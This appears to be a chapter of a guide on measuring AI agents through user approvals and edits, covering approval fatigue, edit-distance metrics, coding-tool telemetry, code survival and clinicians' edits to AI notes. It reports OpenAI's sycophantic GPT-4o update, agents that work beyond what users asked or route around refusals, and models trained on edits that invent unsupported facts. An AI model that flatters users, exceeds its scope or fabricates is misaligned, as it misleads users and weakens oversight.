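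Most commands are safe, so even a careful reviewer would approve most of them. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one approval prompt per session showed a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to argue for replacing the prompts with its own automated check. The testers also had none of their own code at stake, so developers on real projects may be more careful. Still, the decline within a session is what one would expect if people stop reading the prompts.

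A rough calculation shows how little such an approval is worth. Suppose that 1% of an agent's commands are dangerous, and that users approve 98% of the safe ones and, like the testers, 86.4% of the dangerous ones. The chance that an approved command is dangerous is:

(0.01 × 0.864) ÷ (0.01 × 0.864 + 0.99 × 0.98) = 0.88%

The approval has reduced the risk from 1% to 0.88%.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar approval prompts and skipping the review when short of time. Other users may read a prompt and still not understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt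 to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could do anything.

Experienced users also get fewer prompts. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rises to over 40% by a user's 750th session. On many subscription plans, an automated check has handled most approvals by default since August 2026. An operator whose refusal rate fell that month should check whether users were still being asked for approval.

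Refusals are rarer than approvals and more informative, because people who click out of habit click "yes". As *Let the Agent Do It?* points out, agents look for another route after a refusal, so one disputed action can produce several refusals in a row. The number of tasks with at least one refusal is therefore a better measure than the total number of refusals. Some participants also described agents that did more than they had asked without crossing any permission boundary. Such an agent may never trigger a prompt that the user could refuse.

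At the retailer, staff decide whether the agent may open a customer's photo. The time they take helps show whether they read the request, since nobody can read one properly in half a second. The retailer could also run its own version of the experiment by occasionally showing staff a request for a photo from the wrong order, with the real action disabled. If staff approve most of these, their other approvals are poor evidence that they checked the requests.

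### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

If every user gave a careful and honest opinion, all the problems described so far would shrink, but people could still like results that are bad for them.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

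OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, the company added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believes that this and several other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The ratings probably added to the sycophancy because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report separate results for each change, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

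User feedback also influenced the decision to release the new model. OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy before release. It went with the users' positive signals, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for sycophancy to its release process and committed to blocking a launch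 over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

The retailer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose it asks customers to rate the agent's replies, and rewrites the agent's instructions to raise the score. Customers who get $60 for a $20 bowl will tend to be delighted, so the highest-rated version of the agent may also give away the most money. Asking all customers for a rating, instead of waiting for volunteers, wouldn't remove this bias.

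The retailer can check whether overpayment raises ratings in the 2,000 weekly tasks for which a program can independently calculate the amount due. It can compare the ratings from customers who received the right amount with those from customers who received too much. If the overpaid customers give higher scores, the retailer should not use the scores to choose between versions of the agent.

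## How user edits are recorded and measured

Few of the retailer's staff rate drafts, but anyone who wants to change a draft has to edit it before sending it, so edits give the operator feedback without extra work for the user. Measuring an edit requires at least the version the agent delivered and the version the user finally sent or, for code, committed (saved as a set of changes to the project's files).

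### Saving the versions

The retailer could capture edits in five steps:

1. Save the draft and the proposed refund exactly as the staff member will see them. The copy should come from the application that displays the draft, because the agent's trace often omits or shortens the text.
2. Save the email and the refund again when the staff member sends them.
3. If later corrections matter, save another version after a fixed time. Nobody can change an email once it has gone, but staff may adjust the refund over the next 30 days.
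4. Store each version with the task's identifier and a version number.
5. Record whether a user, the agent or other software made each change.

These copies contain personal details, so the retailer also has to protect them.

The retailer should also keep the drafts that staff discard, because otherwise the data will contain only the drafts that staff thought worth editing. If someone deletes a draft and writes a new reply, the software can link the two through the ticket number.

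When a user rejects an output without replacing it, there is no corrected version to save. *NES EXPECTED EDIT CAPTURE*, a guide to an optional feature of GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, explains that after rejecting a suggestion, the developer can type and save the code they wanted. Saving without typing anything records that no edit was needed.

Code is harder to link than email because one commit may combine many edits. Claude Code gives each edit an identifier, `tool_use_id`, which appears with both the permission decision and the result. If the agent makes the commit and the operator has turned on logging of tool details, Anthropic's telemetry can also include the commit's identifier. If a developer commits by hand, the telemetry has no such link, so the operator has to match the agent's edits to the commit by file, text and time.

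### Excluding changes that users did not make

Suppose a draft has 60 words and the retailer's mail software adds a 25-word signature and legal notice. A simple comparison would count 25 inserted words, or 0.42 edits per word, even though nobody edited the draft. The retailer can avoid this by removing the signature and notice before comparing the versions.

For code, the operator can run the same formatting program on both versions before comparing them. Anthropic's analytics dashboard for Claude Code similarly trims spaces, standardises quotation marks and converts everything to lowercase when it looks for the agent's lines in finished code. Lowercasing can hide fixes, since many programming languages treat `total` and `Total` as different names.

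Third-party files copied into a project and files generated by tools are best left out when measuring how much code is later modified, because a tool may replace such a file as a whole, changing every line at once. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined how measurement choices affect studies that follow code after it becomes part of a project. Including these files raised the share of human-written lines later modified from 30.1% to 50.3%, while the share for agents' lines stayed at about 23%.

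The retailer should also separate the agent's own revisions from human edits. Suppose a staff member types "the bowl was $20" in the chat box, the agent writes a second draft, and the staff member sends it unchanged. The distance between the second draft and the sent email is zero, even though the first draft was wrong. The retailer should save both drafts and compare each human edit with the agent's version just before it.

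In a code repository, the account that made a commit is a useful but imperfect guide to who wrote it. Rahman and colleagues found that searching account names for the names of AI companies mislabelled some human employees as agents. A commit from a human account may also contain an agent's work. By default, Claude Code adds a line naming itself as co-author, so the operator can also check for that line.

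### Five measures

The examples below come from 100 invented drafts, of which staff discard 10, send 45 unchanged and send 45 after editing.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Outputs the user accepts ÷ outputs shown | 90 ÷ 100 = 90% |
| Edit rate | Accepted outputs the user changes ÷ accepted outputs | 45 ÷ 90 = 50% |
| Normalised edit distance | Edit distance ÷ length of the agent's output | 6 word edits ÷ 60 words = 0.10 |
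| Time spent editing | Active time between opening and sending a draft | 40 seconds |
| Survival | Share of the accepted output still present after a set time | 54 of 60 words after a day = 90% |

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the agent's output into the user's final version. Suppose the agent writes the nine-word sentence "The refund of $40 will arrive in 5 days".

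If the correct amount is $45, the staff member changes one word. This edit repairs a serious error, but its normalised distance is only 1 ÷ 9 = 0.11.

If $40 was right all along, a staff member with different taste might still write "Your $40 should reach you within five days". This takes eight word edits:

- Replacing "The refund of" with "Your" takes one substitution and two deletions.
- Replacing "will arrive in 5" with "should reach you within five" takes four substitutions and one insertion.
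- "$40" and "days" stay the same.

The normalised distance is 8 ÷ 9 = 0.89 even though the edit fixes no errors, because edit distance measures how much the user rewrote.

The result also depends on the unit. Changing $40 to $45 is one edit in 39 characters, or 0.03. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens instead, scores an unedited response as zero, and adds up the scores over many tasks. A raw total like this is a reasonable estimate of editing effort, but a few long documents can dominate it.

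The normalised distance also depends on which length is used as the denominator. If a staff member adds 90 words to a 60-word draft, dividing by the draft's length gives 90 ÷ 60 = 1.5. Some teams divide by the length of the longer version, which gives 90 ÷ 150 = 0.6 and can never exceed 1. Either method is fine if the operator uses it consistently.

Researchers in machine translation have long used a similar measure, translation edit rate, which divides the number of edits by the length of a reference translation. The reference can be a person's corrected version of the machine's output. Moving a block of words counts as one edit. If a staff member moves the sentence "Please keep the bowl" from the end of an email to the beginning, ordinary edit distance counts four deletions and four insertions, while translation edit rate counts one move.

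Staff could produce a mean distance of 0.1 by changing a tenth of every draft, or by completely rewriting one draft in ten and leaving the rest alone. The operator should therefore report the edit rate alongside the distance, and calculate the typical distance from edited drafts only.

Editing time reflects some effort that edit distance does not. A staff member might spend three minutes checking an invoice and then change one number. If someone presses keys at 0, 4, 6, 190 and 193 seconds, the editing time is 193 seconds, or nine if the software ignores gaps longer than 30 seconds. The three-minute gap could have been the invoice check or a phone call, so the retailer may want to record both figures.

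Operators who test these measures with simulated users should first check that those users leave a draft unchanged when it needs no edits. When Gao and colleagues asked GPT-4 to edit drafts as a user would, it always changed something, even in drafts that already met the user's preferences. They had to add an earlier step in which GPT-4 decided whether the draft needed editing.

### Comparing code and forms by structure

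Word-by-word comparison works poorly for code because changing a single character may alter what the program does, even when adding a line break would not. A structural comparison runs each version through a parser, a program that turns code into a tree of parts such as conditions and function calls. It then compares the trees, so changes in spacing don't count.

Rahman and colleagues also ignored changes to names and values. This made sense because they were studying how long the structure of the code lasts, but it would be a poor way to find errors, since changing `refund_limit = 40` to `refund_limit = 45` would count as no modification. An operator looking for errors can ignore formatting changes but should count changes to values.

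A form is easier to compare, because each field has its own meaning. The final version of the bowl task might look like this:

| Field | Agent's proposal | Final version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | Bowl | Bowl | None |
| Reason | Damaged | Damaged | None |
| Refund | $60 | $20 | −$40 |
| Return needed | No | No | None |

The user changed one of the four fields, but the $40 difference is much more useful than the 25% change rate. The program should treat "$20" and "20.00" as equal. It should also report each field separately. If staff change the refund in 5% of proposals and never change the other three fields, the average change rate across all fields is only 1.25%.

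### Accept and reject counts in coding tools

Claude Code counts each accepted or rejected call to its three editing tools (`Edit`, `Write` and `NotebookEdit`) and records the source of the decision with each count. Many acceptances have the source `config`, which means a setting or saved rule allowed the edit and the user wasn't asked.

Suppose a team's records contain 1,000 acceptances, 900 of them automatic, and 20 rejections by users. The overall acceptance rate is 1,000 ÷ 1,020, or 98%, but the rate for decisions users made is 100 ÷ 120, or 83%. An operator can separate automatic decisions from user decisions by filtering on the source, though less reliably in SDK sessions, where some automatic approvals have a user label.

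An acceptance also comes before the edit takes effect, so it can't show what the developer did with the code afterwards. Anthropic's dashboard counts accepted lines but doesn't subtract those the developer later deletes.

JetBrains, which makes programming tools, defines the acceptance rate differently, as accepted lines divided by generated lines. It treats a line as accepted unless the user discards it or rolls it back. If a developer accepts nine 10-line edits and rejects one 200-line edit, the acceptance rate is 90% counting edits but 31% counting lines (90 of 290).

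An agent's edits may not produce any acceptances to count. GitHub's *Lines of Code metrics* explains that Copilot's agent often edits several files in turn without asking the user to accept each change, so GitHub counts the lines the agent added and deleted. The document's example record has 345 edits by the agent, 2,342 added lines and zero acceptances. An acceptance rate computed from that record would be 0%, even if the user was very happy with the code.

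According to the software vendor Hyrax (2026), data from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shows that the share of agents' changes committed without a separate manual acceptance step rose from 7% on 1 January 2026 to 36.3% by 16 May. Gergely, in *The Pulse*, describes a similar rise in Cursor's data but as a share of developers, so the two accounts differ on the unit. Either way, an acceptance rate based on manual decisions now covers a smaller and probably unrepresentative part of the work.

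Software updates can change these counts. According to GitHub's *Improved accuracy and coverage in Copilot usage metrics reports* (2026), newer versions of Copilot's command-line tool no longer count the same edit twice.

### Edit events in Claude for Microsoft 365

Claude for Microsoft 365 adds Anthropic's model to Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. Anthropic's *Configure a custom OpenTelemetry collector* lists several events related to edits. In Word, events track a proposed edit as the software receives, parses and applies it, and `doc_proposed_edit_reviewed_total` covers its review. In Excel, `cell_edit_collision_total` records that a tool wrote to the sheet while the user was editing. A collision may mean that the user was correcting the agent, or only that both were working at the same time.

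Outlook has no edit events of its own, so if the retailer's staff used Claude there, the retailer would have to save the drafts and sent emails itself.

Each tool span also has a `tool.accept_decision` field, which can show that the user approved the action, a standing approval covered it, or the software queued it for review. None of the listed values means "rejected", so the field can't be used to calculate an acceptance rate.

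The operator also cannot calculate edit distance from the spans alone, because they omit the text of the assistant's responses and by default cut prompts, tool inputs and tool outputs to 4,000 characters each. Suppose Claude passes a 6,000-character letter to a tool and the user leaves it unchanged. Compared with the shortened copy in the span, the final letter appears to have 2,000 inserted characters, or a normalised distance of 0.5.

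The operator can raise the limit to 32,000 characters but still needs the user's final version. The telemetry includes the document's address, which helps the operator find the file. If the storage service keeps old versions, the operator can compare the one from just after the agent's edit with a later one. Otherwise, the operator has to save its own copies.

### How coding products measure retained output

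Users can change a suggestion after accepting it, so coding companies also measure how much of the accepted text remains. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) describes how GitHub did this for the short suggestions that Copilot then offered. GitHub checked each accepted suggestion after 30 seconds and again after two, five and ten minutes. A suggestion was "unchanged" if the text was identical, and "mostly unchanged" if the edit distance was below 33%. By that rule, a sentence about a refund would be mostly unchanged if someone corrected the amount from $40 to $45.

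Ziegler and colleagues compared these measures with a survey in which more than 2,000 users rated their own productivity. Acceptance rate had the strongest correlation with the ratings, but it was still weak, at 0.24. Every measure of retention had a weaker correlation. The survey also measured only how productive users felt, not whether their code was correct.

GitHub later moved away from relying on acceptance rate. Its *The road to better completions* explains that focusing too much on the rate could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also measures accepted-and-retained characters. Suppose developers accept 40 of 100 suggestions from one model and keep all 10 characters of each, for a total of 400. They accept only 30 of 100 from another model but keep 50 characters of each, for a total of 1,500. The second model has a lower acceptance rate but probably saves more typing.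 However, a character count can favour padding, so it should be used alongside other measures.

For Copilot in Microsoft's editor, VS Code, Microsoft's *Monitor agent usage with OpenTelemetry* lists events for accepting or rejecting a whole file or a single block of changes. It also lists periodic measurements of how much AI-generated code survives after acceptance. There are two survival scores, both from 0 to 1:

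- `four_gram` measures text similarity using overlapping pieces of four items, such as characters. "Refund" contains "refu", "efun" and "fund", and "refunds" contains the same three pieces plus "unds".
- `no_revert` measures whether the edit has escaped being undone. If a developer replaces the agent's line with a new one of their own, the similarity score should fall, but this score should stay high unless the new line resembles the original code.

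Microsoft doesn't state the intervals between measurements, so an operator should check the timestamps before it compares two scores.

Anthropic's dashboard identifies Claude Code's lines in merged pull requests by comparing the added lines with the output of sessions from 21 days before the merge to two days after it. If a developer has changed the code by more than 20%, the dashboard no longer credits it to Claude Code. Anthropic calls the figures deliberately conservative, which is sensible for measuring how much code the agent contributed. They are less useful for studying edits, because a heavily corrected line is counted the same way as one the agent never wrote.

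Cursor's *AI Code Tracking API* divides the lines in each commit among accepted autocompletions, accepted agent edits and everything else. In its example, a commit adds 120 lines, of which 50 come from autocompletion and 40 from the agent. Cursor subtracts these from the total and labels the remaining 30 lines "non-AI". This is a poor count of human edits because those lines could include text that the developer pasted from another AI tool.

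### Survival over weeks and months

When operators measure survival over longer periods, they will have tracked some lines for longer than others. Suppose an agent wrote 500 lines that were merged 30 days ago and another 500 that were merged seven days ago. Developers changed 25 lines of each batch on day 5 after its merge, and another 95 lines of the older batch on day 20. In total they have changed 145 of 1,000 lines, an apparent survival rate of 85.5%, but the newer batch hasn't reached day 20 yet.

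The Kaplan–Meier estimate corrects for this:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ ÷ nᵢ) over all times tᵢ up to t

Here dᵢ is the number of lines changed at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number that were still unchanged and under observation just before then. On day 5, 950 of 1,000 lines survive. On day 20, only the 475 remaining lines of the older batch are under observation, and 380 survive. The estimated 30-day survival rate is 0.95 × 0.80 = 76%.

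Rahman and colleagues used this method on open-source projects and estimated that 90.4% of human-written lines were unmodified after 30 days. The estimates were 88.8% for lines written by agents that developers supervise closely, mostly Copilot, and 88.2% for those written by Devin, which works more independently.

How a program tracks lines can matter more than these small gaps. Inserting a line at the top of a file renumbers every line below it, and a program that tracks line numbers may count all of those lines as modified. On the same sample, line-number tracking counted 64.5% of human-written lines as changed by the end of the study, while a program that followed each line through moves and file renames counted 29.0%. Rahman and colleagues checked 300 cases by hand and concluded that most of the extra changes were spurious.

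Large contributions can also dominate the result. *Will It Survive?* (2026), an earlier study of the same projects, gave each pull request equal weight and found that agents' lines were modified later than humans'. When each line counted equally, the difference was no longer statistically significant, because a few large pull requests supplied most of the lines.

Treating every line as independent also creates false confidence, because one commit often changes hundreds of lines together. Rahman and colleagues made 22 comparisons between Devin's code and human code across projects. When they treated lines as independent, Devin's code was modified significantly sooner in 15 of them. When they allowed for similarities within each project, that number fell to three, which is no more than chance would produce.

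## How well user edits indicate errors

Edit distance measures how much of a draft a staff member rewrote, but the operator wants to know whether the draft was wrong. An edit is imperfect evidence of an error because staff send some failed drafts unchanged and edit many sound ones.

### An edit as a diagnostic test

Suppose staff edit 60% of the retailer's failed drafts and 25% of its sound ones. In a week with 800 failures among 10,000 drafts, that gives:

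| | Failed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | 480 | 2,300 | 2,780 |
| Unedited | 320 | 6,900 | 7,220 |

Of the 2,780 edited drafts, 480 failed, or 17%. Of the 7,220 unedited drafts, 320 failed, or 4.4%. Bayes' rule gives the same figures from the rates alone:

P(failed | edited) = (0.60 × 0.08) ÷ (0.60 × 0.08 + 0.25 × 0.92) = 0.048 ÷ 0.278 = 17%

P(failed | unedited) = (0.40 × 0.08) ÷ (0.40 × 0.08 + 0.75 × 0.92) = 0.032 ÷ 0.722 = 4.4%

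An edit raises the chance that a draft was wrong from 8% to 17%, so about five in six edited drafts were fine. Unedited drafts are less likely than average to be wrong, but they are so numerous that they account for 40% of all failures.

The 17% is low because the count mixes corrective edits, which repair something wrong, with preference edits, which change an acceptable draft to suit someone's style or habits. Suppose the retailer counts only drafts with a corrective edit, and finds one in 50% of failed drafts and 3% of sound ones:

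P(failed | corrective edit) = (0.50 × 0.08) ÷ (0.50 × 0.08 + 0.03 × 0.92) = 0.040 ÷ 0.0676 = 59%

The 3% covers fixes too small to make a reviewer reject the draft, such as correcting a typo, and cases where a staff member "corrected" something that was right. The gap between 60% and 50% represents 80 failed drafts that staff edited without fixing the fault, perhaps by making the greeting warmer but leaving in a $60 refund for a $20 bowl.

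Sorting the edits makes an alarm a much more reliable sign of an error, but it barely changes the chance of error in drafts that raise no alarm. A draft without a corrective edit still has a 4.3% chance of being wrong, and that figure falls only if the agent makes fewer errors or staff catch more of them.

The 59% also depends on the failure rate. If another of the retailer's agents fails on only 2% of tasks and staff behave the same way, the chance that a corrective edit marks a failure is 0.010 ÷ 0.0394, or 25%. One agent's figure therefore can't simply be reused for another.

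### Telling corrections from preferences

One email often contains several edits with different causes, so the first step is to separate them. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) defines an atomic edit as the smallest change with a single intent. A staff member who changes $60 to $20 and "Hi" to "Dear Ms Lee" has made two atomic edits.

The simplest way to sort the edits is with a program that extracts the amounts, dates, names and order numbers from both versions and flags the email if any of them differ. This rule would catch the bowl edit. It would also raise a false alarm when someone adds $5 as a goodwill gesture, and it would miss a change from "you can keep the bowl" to "please return the bowl", which involves no number or name.

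A language model can judge such changes in meaning, though the measured accuracy is modest. Jeong and colleagues built a classifier on GPT-5.5 for edits to AI-written hospital summaries and compared it with experts, mostly by a majority vote of three nurse practitioners:

| Question about the edit | Classifier agreed with experts | Experts unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| Does it change clinical content? | 18 of 24 (75%) | 84% |
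| Do the model's inputs support the change? | 117 of 150 (78%) | 63% |
| Would clinicians in general want it, or just this one? | 13 of 25 (52%) | 64% |

The last question comes closest to distinguishing corrections from preferences, and the classifier performed at about chance level on it. The 52% figure is based on 25 edits, so its margin of error is about ±20 points. The experts also often disagreed with one another, so a better model might not help much.

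Sorting errors matter because preference edits are numerous. Suppose each edited draft at the retailer contains one edit, and a classifier mislabels a quarter of the corrections and a quarter of the preference edits. It would label edits as corrections in 320 failed drafts and 713 sound ones, and the 59% would drop to 31%. At 95% accuracy, the figure would be 51%.

The retailer could instead ask the person who made the edit why they made it. Choosing from three buttons ("something was wrong", "my wording", "new information") takes perhaps two seconds per edit, or about an hour and a half a week for 2,780 edited drafts. People in a hurry will tend to press the nearest button, so it helps to shuffle the order and ask about only a random tenth of the edits. A reviewer can then check some of the answers against the drafts.

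The "new information" button exists because many edits, like some chat messages, reflect facts the agent could not have had. Jeong and colleagues looked for such edits in 30,000 visit notes that a commercial AI product drafted and clinicians edited. They estimate that over 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the model's inputs didn't support, such as an observation nobody had spoken aloud. A classifier flagged 57% of the notes, and a manual check of 20 notes upheld 80% of the flags, which gives 0.57 × 0.80 = 46%. The estimate is rough because the manual check covered only 20 notes and the calculation leaves out any notes the classifier missed.

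### PRELUDE and CIPHER

Preference edits are noise to someone looking for errors, but an agent can learn from them. Much of the recent work on this builds on PRELUDE, a framework that Gao and colleagues proposed in 2024. In each round, the agent guesses what the user likes, writes a response, and receives a penalty equal to the edit distance between its response and the user's edited version. The agent aims to minimise the total penalty over many rounds.

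Their algorithm, CIPHER, leaves the model's weights alone and keeps a written description of the user's preferences:

1. It finds the past tasks most similar to the new one (one or five of them) and retrieves the preferences it inferred there.
2. It merges them into one description, such as "informal, short, no closing", and adds that to the agent's instructions.
3. The agent writes, and the user edits.
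4. If the edit is small, CIPHER keeps the description. If it is large, CIPHER asks a language model which preference would explain the edit, and stores the answer for next time.

The user can read the stored descriptions and correct them, which is harder to do with a retrained model.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER over 200 rounds of summarising documents and 200 of writing emails, with GPT-4 as both agent and simulated user. The user's hidden preferences depended on the type of document. Compared with an agent that learned nothing, CIPHER reduced the total edit distance by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. An agent given the true preferences needed far fewer edits than CIPHER, which achieved a little over a third of that agent's reduction for summaries and over three quarters for emails.

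In a small additional check, three people edited 20 summaries, some by CIPHER and some by the agent that knew the true preference. Their instructions were to leave a summary alone if it matched the preference. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unedited and 77% of the other agent's. Even the agent that knew the preference had about a quarter of its summaries edited, although figures from a sample this small could easily be far off.

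These experiments provide little evidence about errors, because the simulated user edited only for style. PRELUDE assumes that a hidden preference drives every edit. If a staff member changed a refund from $60 to $20, CIPHER might infer that this person prefers small refunds and apply that preference to the next customer. The retailer should therefore remove corrective edits before an agent learns preferences from the rest.

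### Edits as example, preference and cost

Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, take the next step and train the model itself. They point out that a single edit provides three kinds of training signal:

- An example: the user's final version is a target for the model to imitate.
- A preference: the user's version is better than the agent's.
- A cost: the edit distance is a penalty for the model to reduce.

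Which of these works best depends on how thoroughly users edit. Imitation works well if users turn a draft into what they wanted. If they fix one thing and leave the rest, the model learns to copy half-finished work. The preference for the edited version is still valid, since that version only has to be better than the original.

Misra and colleagues tested this on Gao's two tasks with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and simulated users. A "strong" user edited for every preference, and a "weak" one for only some of them. The table gives the edit distance that a strong user then needed, divided by the length of the response:

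| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Examples | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

For summaries, imitating a weak user's edits was almost useless, as the theory predicts. Preference training made things worse in one case, and the researchers note that it tended to produce models that repeat themselves. Combining the two was much better for summaries but not for emails. The researchers didn't train a model on cost, because the method was too hard to implement. Instead, they used cost to choose between the trained models during the test, which gave the smallest worst-case shortfall by a small margin.

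Unedited drafts are a problem for monitoring because they are scored as needing no correction and treated as perfect examples. If a busy staff member missed a mistaken $60 refund, the model would learn to repeat it. Misra and colleagues assume that users tend to move a draft towards the best answer, and leave tests with real people to future work.

Jeong and colleagues found a related danger when they trained three small models on hospital summaries with simulated edits, built from summaries that clinicians wrote. The models' summaries became more like the clinicians', but they also contained more claims that the patient's records didn't support. One model's accuracy score fell from 3.4 to 1.9 out of 5. The edits had added facts that the models hadn't been shown, and the models learned to make up similar ones. After the researchers removed those edits, most of the improvement remained, with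 little or no loss of accuracy.

### What people change in practice

Some of the best field evidence comes from medicine, where clinicians must review AI drafts before they sign or send them. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot at the University of California, Davis, in mid-2024. An AI tool listened to patient visits and drafted 7,545 notes for 31 physicians. Edit data were available for 960 of the notes. Physicians left 15% of these untouched and changed 9% of the words in the median note.

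The physicians also graded 356 drafts for errors. Of these, 32% had some flaw, most often an omission, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. If 85% of drafts are edited, then at most 38% of edited drafts have a flaw, and at most about 6% have a serious error. These limits are approximate because the edit rate and the error rates come from different samples, but they fit the idea that most edits don't signal a serious mistake.

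The results by specialty show the same pattern. The ear, nose and throat surgeons gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they graded, yet they changed a median of 34% of the words in their notes. Family doctors reported more errors but changed 8%. With only three ear, nose and throat surgeons, this evidence is anecdotal, but a dashboard that ranked specialties by edit rate would have placed their drafts last despite their perfect scores.

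Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined the content of the edits in 200 notes from another Californian hospital system. They sorted 713 edited passages, each of which could have several labels:

| What the edit changed | Share of edited passages |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
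| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Terminology | 11.6% |
| Language and style | 7.2% |

The labelling scheme may make factual corrections look more common than they are. Its "language and style" group covers only politeness and expressions of certainty, and it has no label for reorganising or shortening a note, although the researchers found that clinicians did both frequently. A change to the content also doesn't show that the draft was wrong. For example, changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" adds a detail that may not have been in the information used to write the draft. Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, and their eight coders agreed only moderately (κ = 0.57).

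Edits to certainty are especially hard to classify. Clinicians often changed phrases such as "due to" to "likely due to", and *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that they added such hedges more often than they removed them. Some of these edits may only reflect a cautious writing style, but a draft that presents a guess as a diagnosis contains a significant error. The retailer has the same problem when a staff member changes "your refund will arrive on Friday" to "should arrive on Friday".

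Health workers often ignore AI-drafted messages to patients. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers in New York used 19% of the drafts. Usage rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved the model's instructions, so users respond to quality. But the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that never got a reply, and the fact that those drafts went unused doesn't show whether the agent made mistakes.

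Edits to a coding agent's code record repairs that developers make without complaint, but they need to be compared with a baseline. In the projects that Rahman and colleagues followed, developers modified human-written lines nearly as often as agents' lines, so most changes to an agent's code probably have causes that also affect human-written code, such as new requirements or ordinary bugs.

Translation agencies have long paid people to correct machine output, with instructions on how much to change. In "light" post-editing, the translator fixes only what is wrong or unclear. "Full" post-editing also covers style, so the same machine translation will get far more edits. The retailer could similarly ask staff to fix only errors for one week, which would give it a cleaner count of corrective edits without a classifier.

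### Errors that users leave in place

An experiment with known errors measures more directly what users miss. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the replies contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, between 13 and 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors, and 35–45% of the faulty drafts were sent unedited. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error. Even so, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

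These physicians edited 55–65% of the faulty drafts, close to the 60% assumed for the retailer, but properly fixed only 25–35%, compared with the assumed 50%. If the retailer's staff fixed 30% of the failures, 560 a week would get through instead of 400, and a corrective edit would indicate a failure 47% of the time instead of 59%. The physicians knew no real patient would read their replies, which may have made them careless, but they also knew researchers were watching.

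One reason for such misses is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite evidence against it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. The review also raises the concern that fluent text from a language model strengthens the bias, but notes that the studies it covers didn't test this directly.

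Omissions may be particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there, according to *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare. At the retailer, a user can see a wrong amount on the page but has to go back to the customer's email to notice that a second question went unanswered. A count of corrective edits will therefore tend to understate how common omissions are.

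Careful checking can still catch errors. The same review cites evidence that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A language model's mistakes may be harder to catch, though, because they usually read well, while a misheard word often produces obvious nonsense.

Checking takes time, which people at work may not have. *For the record* describes simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. If the retailer expects staff to clear 40 emails an hour, they have 90 seconds for each, and opening the invoice could use up most of that. The retailer can at least identify drafts that were sent too quickly for anyone to have read them. At 240 words a minute, a 60-word draft takes 15 seconds to read, so one sent after four seconds should count as "unread" instead of "accepted".

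### Does a falling edit rate mean a better agent?

Companies often treat a falling edit rate as a sign of progress. The table tests this on the retailer's figures, starting from the rates at the beginning of this section:

| What changes | Drafts edited | Drafts with a corrective edit | Failures | Failures that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.8% | 6.8% | 800 | 400 |
| The agent makes half as many errors | 26.4% | 4.9% | 400 | 200 |
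| The agent learns the house style, which halves preference edits | 17.3% | 6.8% | 800 | 400 |
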